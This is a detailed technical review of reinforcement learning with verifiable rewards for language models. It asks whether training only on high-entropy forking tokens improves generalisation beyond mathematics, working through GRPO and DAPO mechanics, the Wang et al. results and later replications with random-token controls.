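# Do high-entropy tokens help language models trained by reinforcement learning generalise beyond their training tasks?

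## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Usually one candidate gets nearly all the probability, but at a minority of positions several candidates share it. Researchers call the tokens generated at those positions high-entropy tokens, or forking tokens. The claim is that emphasising these tokens in training may help a model on tasks unlike its training tasks. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* after they trained a model on mathematics, updating it only at such tokens, and found that it also did better on programming problems.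 They wrote cautiously that high-entropy tokens "may be associated with the generalization capabilities of reasoning models".

### One step of training

A step of RLVR starts from a question with a checkable answer. One example, from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is the sum of the prime numbers below 20. The model writes several complete responses, called rollouts, each with its own reasoning. A short program extracts the final answer from each rollout and, without grading the reasoning, gives a reward of 1 if the answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming questions, the check usually means running the code against unit tests.

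The rewards then have to become an instruction to change the model. The standard method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It scores each rollout against the others written for the same question:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group, and Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage. Suppose the model writes eight rollouts and two reach the correct answer, 77. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A single success among sixteen attempts would get about +3.9, so rare successes are weighted heavily. If all the rollouts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This seriously limits training on problems the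 model almost never solves.

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake as well as the correction, along with every comma and bracket. This is full-token training, in which every token contributes to the update. Token masking instead drops some tokens from the calculation, so that only the rest update the model.

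For each token that remains, the algorithm computes a ratio r: the token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where the clip function holds r between the two bounds and ε is usually 0.2. In words, training raises the probability of tokens from above-average rollouts and lowers the probability of tokens from below-average ones, but it stops earning credit once a token has moved about 20% in the desired direction. The original version also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts away from a fixed reference model.

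*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio r past the bound but doesn't put a hard limit on the update. Right after the model has written its rollouts, r equals 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect until after the first update. The *DeepSeekMath* run made only one update per batch of rollouts, so clipping can hardly have mattered there. Later runs commonly make eight or sixteen updates per batch.

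### Token entropy

Entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities spread at one position:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. If one token has probability 0.97 and another 0.03, the entropy is about 0.13 nats. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is about 1.03. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely, as in a fair coin toss. When Wang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B answer competition mathematics problems, just over half the tokens came from positions with an entropy below 0.01, and the top fifth began at 0.672. So high-entropy tokens, in their sense, come from positions where the model's prediction was about as uncertain as a coin toss, or more so.

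Entropy is a property of the model's whole probability distribution at a position, not of the word chosen there. The word "since" may open a line of argument where several words were plausible, and a few lines later complete a phrase where nothing else fits. Only the first "since" is a forking token. Wang and colleagues list words that tend to appear at forks, such as "however", "suppose" and "thus", but the list is based on averages over many occurrences, so training on those words wherever they appear would be a different method.

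Entropy is also easily confused with surprisal, which is −ln p for the token the model drew. *STARE* (2026) distinguishes the two, and they can differ widely. At the position with probabilities 0.97 and 0.03, the model will occasionally draw the 3% token. That token has a surprisal of 3.5 nats, but the position's entropy is only 0.13 nats, so a filter that keeps the most uncertain fifth of positions would normally discard it. If the model learns mainly from unlikely tokens, an entropy filter will miss some of them.

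Comparisons between papers can also confuse two measures of entropy. "The top 20%" refers to the highest-entropy tokens in a batch, which exist even when the model is confident about nearly every token. Researchers also report the average token entropy of a whole run, which measures how undecided the model is overall. A training run can keep a high average without selecting any tokens, so evidence about one measure does not necessarily apply to the other.

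### Clip-higher and entropy collapse

Average entropy tends to fall during RLVR, and researchers call a steep fall entropy collapse. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua, reports entropy collapse in its first GRPO runs, where rollouts for some questions were nearly identical. This hurts GRPO because it learns from differences between rollouts.

DAPO is a modified version of GRPO. It drops the penalty for drifting from the reference model, discards questions on which all rollouts get the same reward, and adds a graded penalty for overlong responses. It also averages the loss over all tokens in the batch. GRPO averages within each response first and then across responses, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. Clip-higher, the change aimed at entropy, raises the upper bound on r from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound at 0.8.

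The upper bound restricts rare tokens most. If a token in a successful rollout has probability 0.01, the usual setting stops rewarding increases beyond 0.012. A token at 0.9 has a nominal ceiling of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clip-higher raises the rare token's ceiling only to 0.0128, but the gains compound across batches. A token that reached its ceiling on every batch would need about 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 under the usual bound and about 16 under the looser one.

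*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that clipping upward changes in a token's probability lowers entropy and clipping downward changes raises it, provided that the model concentrates most of its probability on a few tokens, as pretrained language models do. Loosening the upper clip, known as clip-higher, therefore counteracts entropy collapse. Measurements in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) support this, since the tokens that hit the upper bound tended to be ones whose updates raise entropy. However, clip-higher has no effect when each batch gets only one update, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which it delayed the collapse but did not stop it on its own.

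In the *DAPO* experiments, adding clip-higher raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 36 to 38. This gain was in-distribution, since training and testing both used mathematics. Wang and colleagues used DAPO both with and without masking, so clip-higher already let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further in their full-token baseline, and any gain from masking was in addition to that effect.

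### Which tasks count as different

Out-of-distribution (OOD) means different from the training tasks, but the term conveys little unless the difference is stated. For example, *DeepSeekMath* used reinforcement learning on questions related to two English mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and classed every other benchmark as out-of-domain. One of those was CMATH, which also consists of school mathematics problems but is in Chinese. The score on it rose from 84.6% to 88.8%.

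A test can differ from a model's training tasks in difficulty, domain or form of interaction. A model trained on easier competitions might face olympiad questions, and a model trained on mathematics might have to write a program. The form of interaction changes when a model trained with ordinary RLVR is given an agentic task, such as repairing a code repository. In ordinary RLVR, the model reads a question, writes one response and stops, and Lambert notes that the response typically has no influence on what the model sees next. In an agentic task, the model runs a command, reads the output and has to act again in a situation that its earlier choices created. A gain on one of these shifts is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model could carry careful step-by-step reasoning from algebra to programming puzzles and still be very bad at recovering from a failed command.

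The programming test behind the claim is LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) built from contest problems on the sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model gets a problem statement with a few example tests, writes a program, and succeeds only if the program passes every hidden test. The original release had about 17 hidden tests per problem. Each problem carries its publication date, so evaluators can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. One DeepSeek model's scores dropped sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, which suggests that it had seen older ones in training.

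For a model trained on mathematics, LiveCodeBench's main task changes the domain but not the form of interaction. The model still receives a short, self-contained problem and gives one answer, which a program checks. The benchmark also has a self-repair task, in which the model is shown the error from its failed program and tries again. This is slightly closer to agentic work, but still far from working in a repository. Language models are also trained on a great deal of code in pretraining, so "out-of-distribution" here refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. Training on mathematics may draw out programming ability that was already present.

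### Pass@1 and pass@k

Most results come as pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, which evaluators often estimate by averaging over 16 or 32 attempts per problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator now in general use. Draw n samples for a problem, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

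pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized draws that contain no correct sample. Their Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% when it had 100.

Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@10. On a test of four problems, one model might always solve the same problem and never the other three, while another solves each problem on a quarter of its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 25%. With ten attempts per problem, the first still scores 25%, but the second scores about 94%.

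This matters for arguments about entropy because a model that varies its attempts has an advantage at large k. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models did best at pass@1 with a sampling temperature of 0.2 and best at pass@100 with 0.8 (temperature controls how freely the model departs from its likeliest tokens). *DeepSeekMath* reports that on GSM8K and MATH, both in-distribution, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority votes among samples but not pass@k. Its authors took this to mean that the model had become more reliable at producing answers it could already produce. A rise in pass@1 on programming problems could likewise come from greater reliability on problems the model could already solve, without it becoming able to solve new ones.

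### Three claims to keep apart

People cite results about forking tokens for three different claims.

The *learning claim* is that high-entropy tokens matter for learning the training domain. Researchers can test it entirely within mathematics, by training with and without those tokens and comparing scores on mathematics problems. Most experiments on token selection are of this type, and they do not measure transfer.

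The *transfer claim* is that runs which keep or emphasise high-entropy tokens score better out of distribution. Testing it requires a benchmark that differs from the training tasks in a stated way, as in the LiveCodeBench comparison by Wang and colleagues. The claim concerns only scores, so it can be true simply because better learning of the training tasks carries over to other tasks. For example, a run that has learned more mathematics may also be somewhat better at programming.

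The *causal claim* is that the emphasis on uncertain tokens produces the OOD gain. Someone designing a training method needs to know whether this is true. Wang and colleagues also rely on it when they conjecture that forking tokens help to explain why reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates given responses. Masking helps to test the claim because it is an intervention. If two sets of runs share a starting model, data and number of steps, and differ only in the mask, then a difference in results that persists across repeated runs comes from the mask.

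But a mask that keeps a fifth of the tokens changes which tokens the model learns from, how many there are, and how large the total update is. A control run that keeps a random fifth can separate the effect of the choice of tokens from the effect of their number. Comparing the runs at equal mathematics scores can separate transfer from general progress. Suppose the entropy mask beats full-token training by five points on mathematics and two on programming. This would be one result in favour of the transfer claim. If a random mask gains the same two points on programming, however, the gain did not depend on choosing high-entropy tokens.

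## Training only on the most uncertain tokens

Wang and colleagues measured where a reasoning model is uncertain, then trained new models at only those positions. The work was released in June 2025 and appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. Almost all of it concerns mathematics, and the programming test takes up one paragraph and one graph.

### Where a reasoning model is uncertain

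Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an already trained reasoning model from Alibaba, answer the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at a sampling temperature of 1.0, and computed the entropy at each of more than a million token positions. The top fifth had entropies above 0.672 nats, and they used that value as the cut-off for a forking token.

The researchers averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times, then compared the 100 tokens with the highest averages to the 100 with the lowest. The high group contains words that change the direction of an argument ("wait", "unless"), give a reason ("because") or introduce a premise ("assume", "define", "given"). The low group consists largely of word endings, pieces of mathematical expressions and fragments of source code. Word endings are easy to predict once a model has written the first half of a long word. If code is just as predictable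 when a model answers programming questions, any benefit of the mask on those questions would have to come mostly through the reasoning that precedes the program.

They then tested whether the uncertain positions behave like forks. As the model wrote, they used one temperature where the entropy exceeded 0.672 and another elsewhere, and measured the average AIME score. Lowering the temperature hurt the score much more at the forks than elsewhere. Raising it gave much better results at the forks than at other positions, where it could turn the output into nonsense.

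Arithmetic explains part of this asymmetry. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.97 and 0.03. Halving the temperature changes them to about 0.999 and 0.001, which hardly matters because the model already picked the first token almost every time. Doubling the temperature changes them to about 0.85 and 0.15, and a model with a 15% chance of an unlikely choice at each of four positions out of five will soon write gibberish. The test does show that a model's output can stay good with more variation at forks but not elsewhere. However, it only covers sampling from a finished model, so it can't show that a model learns more from those positions in training.

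Wang and colleagues also measured whether training changes which positions are most uncertain. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO for 1,360 steps and had the trained model write 16 responses to every question in six mathematics benchmarks. They then ran the same text through the base model and several intermediate versions, and marked the 20% of positions where each version was most uncertain. Of these positions, 86.67% were the same for the base model and the final model, compared with about 20% expected if the two sets were unrelated. The overlap with the base model was about 99% after 112 steps, about 93% from step 160 to step 800, and about 87% from step 864 onwards.

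Training also changed entropy mostly at positions where it was already high, and the higher it was at the start, the more it tended to rise. Reinforcement learning seems to mainly adjust choices at forks that pretraining had already created. This evidence comes from one model on mathematics questions, so it is unclear whether the forks in programming answers are equally stable.

### The mask

The mask adds one factor to DAPO's objective. Training maximises

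J = (1/N) Σ m · min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.28)·A )

The sum runs over all N tokens in the batch, and r and A are the probability ratio and the advantage, as before. The new factor m is 1 if the entropy at the token's position is at least τ, and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is chosen so that m is 1 for 20% of the tokens. Setting m to 1 everywhere gives ordinary DAPO.

With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, one round of training goes like this:

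1. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and a program checks the answers. Questions on which every response got the same reward drop out, and sampling continues until the batch holds 512 questions.
2. Each response gets its advantage from the comparison with the others in its group.
3. The batch splits into 16 parts of 32 questions. For the first part, the current model computes the entropy at every position.
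4. The top fifth of positions keep their place in the loss, and the rest count as zero.
5. The model takes one update, and the next part goes through steps 3 and 4 with the updated model.

Step 3 calculates entropy using the current model, not the earlier version that generated the responses, so the set of forks can shift slightly during a round. Wang and colleagues describe the threshold as applying within each "(micro-)batch", so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose between the full batch and a micro-batch, the smaller slice that fits in memory at once.

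The masked tokens remain in the response, so the model still conditions on them when it generates later tokens, and the reward still depends on the whole answer. Updates at the high-entropy tokens also change predictions at other positions, because the model uses the same weights for every token. The model must still generate each response in full, which takes a large part of the compute in this kind of training.

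Because the threshold applies to a whole batch, responses don't all contribute the same share of their tokens. Suppose a batch had only two responses, one of 10,000 tokens and one of 5,000, and the mask kept 3,000 tokens. If the first response had more high-entropy tokens, 2,500 of the 3,000 might come from it and only 500 from the second. The model would then learn from a quarter of the first response and a tenth of the second.

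The divisor N counts all the tokens, including the masked ones, so each remaining token has the same weight as in full-token training, and masking only removes the other tokens' terms from the loss. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), which proposes a rival way of choosing tokens, instead divides its loss by the number of selected tokens, which makes each one count five times as much. The common optimiser Adam cancels most of a constant factor like this because it divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients. Even so, the experiments in two papers that both train on "the top 20%" may differ slightly.

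Wang and colleagues trained on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics questions with integer answers. They started from the base versions of Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which had been pretrained but had no reasoning training. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. Responses could run to 20,480 tokens, and the learning rate was a constant 10⁻⁶, with no warm-up. They added no entropy bonus. The full-token runs used the same recipe, so the two sets of runs should differ only in the mask.

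Public training libraries now include the method. In ms-swift, users set the parameter top_entropy_quantile to 0.2, and a second setting, log_entropy, records the entropy during training. Hugging Face's library TRL offers a configuration for replicating the main results, but it doesn't support dynamic sampling, which removes questions whose responses all got the same reward.

That omission could matter more for a masked run than for an ordinary one, because the mask picks tokens by entropy and ignores the advantage. If every response to a question fails, the model learns nothing from that question, but its uncertain tokens still count towards the 20%. Lv and colleagues point out that an entropy mask may also select tokens whose updates clipping has already blocked. A replication in TRL could therefore train on fewer useful tokens than the original, and a weaker result would be hard to interpret.

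### Results on mathematics

All scores below are in-distribution accuracies, averaged over 16 responses per question. The last three columns give the change in accuracy from training on all tokens to training on only the top 20%.

| Benchmark | 32B, all tokens | 32B, top 20% | Change, 32B | Change, 14B | Change, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.83 | 63.54 | +7.71 | +5.21 | +1.25 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.63 | 56.67 | +11.04 | +4.79 | +0.83 |
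| AMC 2023 | 91.88 | 94.22 | +2.34 | +2.03 | −0.625 |
| MATH500 | 94.36 | 94.88 | +0.52 | +1.37 | +0.46 |
| Minerva | 45.70 | 45.82 | +0.12 | +1.03 | +0.48 |
| OlympiadBench | 66.16 | 69.02 | +2.86 | +3.48 | +0.76 |
| Average | 66.59 | 70.69 | +4.10 | +2.99 | +0.53 |

The 8B model did about equally well with or without the mask, even though the mask excluded four fifths of the tokens from training. The larger models did better with the mask. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a scaling trend and suggest that small models lack the capacity to benefit from the extra exploration.

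The trend is narrower than the averages suggest. The two AIME sets account for about three quarters of the 32B model's total gain, and each has only 30 problems, so 11 points on AIME 2025 means about three more problems solved per pass through the set. On MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, the 14B model gained more than the 32B model, though the full-token model already scored 94% on MATH500, which left little room to improve. The larger models clearly did better on hard competition problems with the mask, but the evidence that the benefit keeps growing with size comes mostly from the 60 AIME problems.

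Wang and colleagues also varied the share of tokens they kept. The 8B model performed about the same with the top 10%, 20% or 50%. The 14B and 32B models did slightly worse with 10% than with 20%, and much worse with 100%. The exact figure of 20% therefore doesn't seem critical, and the researchers say another setting might call for a different one.

In the reverse experiment, the 8B model was trained on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, and performance fell substantially. Together with the main result, this is good evidence for the learning claim within mathematics. The 8B model could do without the low-entropy tokens but not the high-entropy ones, even though there were four times as many low-entropy tokens. These results don't show whether a random fifth of the tokens would have worked just as well, which other researchers have since tested.

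The researchers attribute the gains to exploration. A model whose entropy stays high for longer tries more approaches and may find better ones. From early in training until the scores began to level off, the model's average entropy was higher when it trained on the most uncertain 20% of tokens than when it trained on 10%, 50% or all of them.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, give a reason to doubt that training at forks keeps a model undecided as a general rule. They worked out how one update changes the entropy at a position. For a token with probability p, at a position with entropy H, the token's contribution to the change is proportional to

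−A · p(1 − p) · (ln p + H)

The sign depends on whether the token was more or less surprising than typical for its position. At a position with probabilities 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy H is about 0.13. Rewarding the likely token makes the last bracket positive, so entropy falls. Rewarding the unlikely token makes it strongly negative, so entropy rises. Punishing either token has the opposite effect.

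An entropy mask selects tokens by their entropy H, without regard to their probability p or advantage A, so it doesn't determine whether entropy rises or falls. Hao and colleagues also measured larger entropy changes at high-entropy positions than at low-entropy ones. With two methods that give high-entropy tokens larger advantages, they found that entropy collapsed faster than under plain GRPO once it had started to fall. Those methods reweight tokens rather than drop them, so the result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' curves, but it suggests that the curves could look different with another model or training recipe.

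Two further runs add less evidence than they seem to. The first continued training the masked 32B model with a limit of 29,696 tokens per response, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.54 to 68.12. No full-token run was extended in the same way, so the gain shows the effect of longer responses and more training, not of the mask.

The other run used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to test the method outside the Qwen family. Llama answered only about 1% of the training questions correctly and often got stuck repeating words. Wang and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-32B write solutions, fine-tuned Llama on 10,000 correct ones, and used the remaining 7,398 questions for reinforcement learning. The masked run again did better on AIME 2024, but both runs scored low, and Wang and colleagues call the evidence "less convincing" than the Qwen results. The test was also not fully independent of Qwen, because Llama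 had just learned to reason by copying a Qwen model.

### The programming result

To test out-of-distribution performance, Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of their 32B models, trained on DAPO-Math-17K, on LiveCodeBench v5 contest problems from August 2024 to February 2025. One model was trained on the top 10% of tokens by entropy, one on the top 20% and one on all tokens. The 10% and 20% models both scored higher than the model trained on all tokens.

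They show this in a graph of accuracy during training and don't give the size of the gap in the text. Accuracy varied so much between measurements that they smoothed the curves with a window of 10. The benchmark is also fairly small. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), which used version 5 with problems up to January 2025, counts 279 problems, so each is worth about 0.36 percentage points. Noise is one of several rival explanations for the gap, along with the masked models' longer responses.

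Wang and colleagues say that the masked runs "significantly" outperform full-token training. Apart from the possible association with generalisation, however, they conclude only that keeping a small subset of high-entropy tokens "could potentially enhance the generalization ability of reasoning models". The programming result does not appear in the abstract or on the project page, and they list training on programming data as future work.

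The result supports the transfer claim for one model size and one change of domain. It is much weaker evidence for the causal claim, because the masked 32B model also scored 4.10 points higher on average in mathematics, which alone could explain the gain in programming. Wang and colleagues also say that the mask made the 32B model's training more stable. If the full-token run was unstable, it would be a weak baseline for both mathematics and programming.

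The 10% run doesn't show whether the gain in programming came from better mathematics. At 32B, it was slightly worse than the 20% run at mathematics, but it beat full-token training at both mathematics and programming. The 8B models would have made a better comparison because their mathematics averages were nearly equal, at 54.23 with the mask and 53.71 without it. A clear gap between them on LiveCodeBench would have been hard to attribute to better mathematics, but the published comparison covers only the 32B model.

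### Attempts to repeat it

Other groups have retested the mask, usually as a baseline for their own methods. Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same data and tested it on the same six mathematics benchmarks, averaging two runs. The mask scored 44.8 on average and plain GRPO 44.2. The whole gain came from AIME 2024, where the mask was 3.9 points ahead; the changes on the other five benchmarks added up to slightly less than zero. Clip-higher without the mask scored 44.7. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which also covers only mathematics, the mask and full-token training scored almost the same, at 34.35 and 34.39.

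Wang and colleagues also found almost no gain in their smallest model, so these results agree with the original paper more than they might seem to. The large gains came at 14B and 32B, and most of the follow-ups have used smaller models. *GMTS* (Lv and colleagues) used models of up to 8B. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the mask with its own selection rule on models from 1.5B to 7B and tested them only on the AIME and AMC competitions.

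The advantage may also depend on the type of problem. In *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026), training on only the 10% or 20% highest-entropy tokens beat full-token training on AIME 2024 but did worse than it on reasoning about images. The paper's explanation is that entropy misses many of the tokens that depend on the image. This problem may not arise with code, which is text, but the result is evidence against assuming that the mask helps in every domain.

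The method in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) keeps low-entropy tokens in training, on the view that they carry much of the model's factual knowledge, but constrains them differently from high-entropy tokens. It aims to preserve the base model's existing abilities while the model explores. If low-entropy tokens do carry that knowledge, masking them could hurt performance on tasks that depend more on knowledge, even if it appears harmless on mathematics tests.

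No published study appears to have repeated the programming comparison, in which models train on mathematics with and without the mask and then take a programming test. Lv and colleagues report LiveCodeBench scores for the entropy mask, but their models had trained on KodCode, a set of programming problems, so the scores are in-distribution. Hao and colleagues also trained on code for their programming tests, and in those tests they compared only their own method with GRPO.

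The model, dataset and benchmark needed for a replication are in common use. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), which study other ways of controlling entropy, both describe training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K and then testing it on LiveCodeBench. Training that model once with the mask and once without it would repeat the test at 7B. The mask made so little difference to mathematics scores at that size that the two models would probably be close to equal on mathematics, as the comparison requires. Repeating the original result would take the 32B model and much more compute.

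## Is entropy the property that matters?

Training on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens matches full-token training in small models and beats it in larger ones. This may be because most of what a model can learn comes from uncertain tokens, or because RLVR has more tokens than it needs and almost any fifth would work. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare the most uncertain fifth with a random fifth, not just with all the tokens.

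### What to expect from random tokens

Each token contributes a gradient, which is a direction in which to change the model's weights, and a full-token update follows the average of these gradients. A random sample of tokens gives an unbiased estimate of that average, much as a poll of random voters estimates an election result. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* gives the expected squared error of the estimate as approximately

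(1 − s)·V / (s·T)

where s is the share of tokens kept, T is the number of tokens and V is the average squared length of one token's gradient. When s is 0.2, the error is 4V/T. Suppose a batch has a million tokens and V is 10,000 times the squared length of the full gradient. The squared error is then only 4% of the full gradient's squared length, and the two updates point in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.98). So there is good reason to expect random tokens to work fairly well.

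The formula doesn't cover the entropy mask, which picks tokens with unusually large gradients. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, show that an update changes the model's raw score for a token in proportion to A(1 − p), where A is the advantage and p is the token's probability. The probability-weighted average of 1 − p is about 0.06 at a position where the possible tokens have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, and 0.62 where they have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each position where the model is confident therefore contributes little to an update that uses all tokens. A random mask keeps as many tokens as the entropy mask but produces an update of a different size, so a difference in their results could partly reflect the size of the update.

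### Random tokens against uncertain tokens

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, by researchers at Baidu and Peking University, compared training Qwen3-8B-Base on a random 20% of tokens with training it on all tokens. In a quick version of the experiment, which used 40% of the training data and samples of the test questions, the model scored 42.60 with the random tokens and 43.55 with all tokens. The loss of about one point is small, but the ratio of the two scores, 97.8%, overstates how much of the gain from training was kept, because the model would have scored above zero without any training.

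The full-data version also included the entropy mask. These are in-distribution accuracies, with the spread across repeated runs:

| Tokens used | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 ± 0.89 | 34.24 ± 1.07 | 25.69 ± 1.41 | 71.80 ± 1.31 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 1.84 ± 1.34 | 33.67 ± 0.46 | 27.47 ± 1.52 | 74.41 ± 0.98 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |
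| Random 20% | 8.12 ± 0.96 | 32.83 ± 1.33 | 22.94 ± 1.52 | 70.91 ± 1.13 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |

On average, the entropy mask beat random tokens by 0.65 points, which is less than the spread of either. Over the three benchmarks other than AIME, the entropy mask averaged 45.2, full-token training 43.9 and random tokens 42.2, but on AIME the entropy mask did worst and random tokens did best.

This result fits poorly with the idea that uncertain tokens matter most on hard problems, since Wang and colleagues found their largest gains on AIME. But scores this low depend on very few problems. If the test used one year's 30 questions, the two masks differed by about two solved problems per pass through the set. Unlike the original, the recipe also left out dynamic sampling and took the top 20% of tokens within each response instead of across the batch.

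The researchers also trained on the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy. Accuracy stayed close to zero on most benchmarks, and the responses eventually shrank to almost nothing. So the choice of tokens matters. A random fifth works because it includes some high-entropy tokens, and the model apparently doesn't need all of them. All the study's tests were in mathematics.

Its main subject is actually a different quantity, attention entropy, and its results on that are easy to mistake for results about forking tokens. As a model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that controls how much information it takes from there. Attention entropy measures how widely those weights spread:

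−Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ / ln N

where aⱼ is the weight on earlier position j and N is the number of positions the model can see. Token entropy concerns what the model might write next, and attention entropy concerns which parts of the text it draws on. Across 97,995 tokens, the correlation between them was −0.19. "Wait" and "Since", for example, tend to have high token entropy but low attention entropy.

Five of eight runs collapsed when the researchers trained on the 20% of tokens with the highest attention entropy, which they call explorers. This isn't evidence that training on forking tokens is unstable. The method with the highest average score in the paper, 37.40, also weights tokens by attention entropy.

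*Entropy Is Not Enough*, from Fudan University, reports a much clearer advantage for high-entropy tokens on text, but not on questions about images. The table compares the paper's two experiments with the one above.

| | *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | *Entropy Is Not Enough*, text | *Entropy Is Not Enough*, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct |
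| Training questions | DeepScaleR and MATH | 54,400 | 2,100 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 8,192 | 10,240 | 2,048 |
| Test | Four mathematics benchmarks | AIME 2024 | Five image benchmarks |
| All tokens | 34.39 | 19.98 | 56.53 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 34.35 | 21.38 | 56.24 |
| Random 20% | 33.70 | 16.42 | 56.04 |

In the text experiment, which was in-distribution, the entropy mask beat random tokens by almost five points. The Fudan researchers ran each setting three times, and the worst entropy run (20.01) still beat the best random run (17.20). The mask's lead over full-token training is less certain, because the individual runs overlap. The paper labels its ± figures as standard deviations, but they match the variances of the three runs, so they understate the noise wherever the variance is below 1.

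The five-point gap is harder to interpret because training on a random 80% of tokens scored only 17.40, with all three runs below every full-token run. By the formula above, keeping 80% should produce a sixteenth of the squared error of keeping 20%, so dropping a random fifth of the tokens should do little harm. Something other than the choice of tokens may have lowered the random runs' scores, and the same problem could account for part of the entropy mask's lead. In the Baidu experiment, dropping four fifths of the tokens at random lowered the average score by only 0.69 points and raised the AIME score.

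AIME 2024 was also the only text benchmark in the Fudan study. The two papers report opposite results on it, with the entropy mask scoring five points above random tokens in one and six points below in the other. More mathematics benchmarks would have helped show whether the models, the training recipes or the small size of the test caused the difference.

On images, the three methods were nearly equal. To check how many image-dependent tokens entropy misses, the Fudan researchers added noise to the images and found the tokens whose predictions changed most. The 20% of tokens with the highest entropy included only 59% of these. They attributed this to the image often making the model more confident.

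This can explain why the entropy mask fell short of full-token training, but not why it barely beat random tokens. A random fifth of tokens would include only about 20% of the image-dependent ones, yet training on it scored almost as well. More likely, the experiment had little power to distinguish the methods. The starting model averaged about 52.2 on these five benchmarks, so full-token training added only 4.3 points, and training on random tokens added 3.9. The experiment also used far fewer questions and much shorter responses than the text experiment.

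Most of the image benchmarks are mathematical, but HallusionBench tests whether a model perceives pictures correctly. Its average scores over the three runs were 69.65 for the entropy mask, 69.37 for random tokens and 69.50 for all tokens. This is a rare comparison of high-entropy and random tokens outside mathematics, and it shows no meaningful difference.

The researchers' own method, VEPO, selects tokens that are both uncertain and dependent on the image. It averaged 58.82 on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.11 for training on all tokens. Entropy contributed to this result, but less than either measure of image dependence. Removing the entropy part lowered the average to 57.89, while removing either measure of image dependence lowered it to about 56.1.

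None of these experiments used a model larger than 8B parameters, so the original gains at 14B and 32B, including the programming result, still lack a comparison with training on randomly chosen tokens.

### Where training changes the model

Researchers can also look for important tokens by comparing a model before and after training. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, took responses written by trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. At each position they computed the next-token probabilities of both the trained model and the base model, and measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence:

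JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two models' distributions, and M is their average. The divergence is 0 when the models agree exactly and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. If two tokens are equally likely before training and have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards, the divergence is about 0.10, which is the researchers' threshold for a large change.

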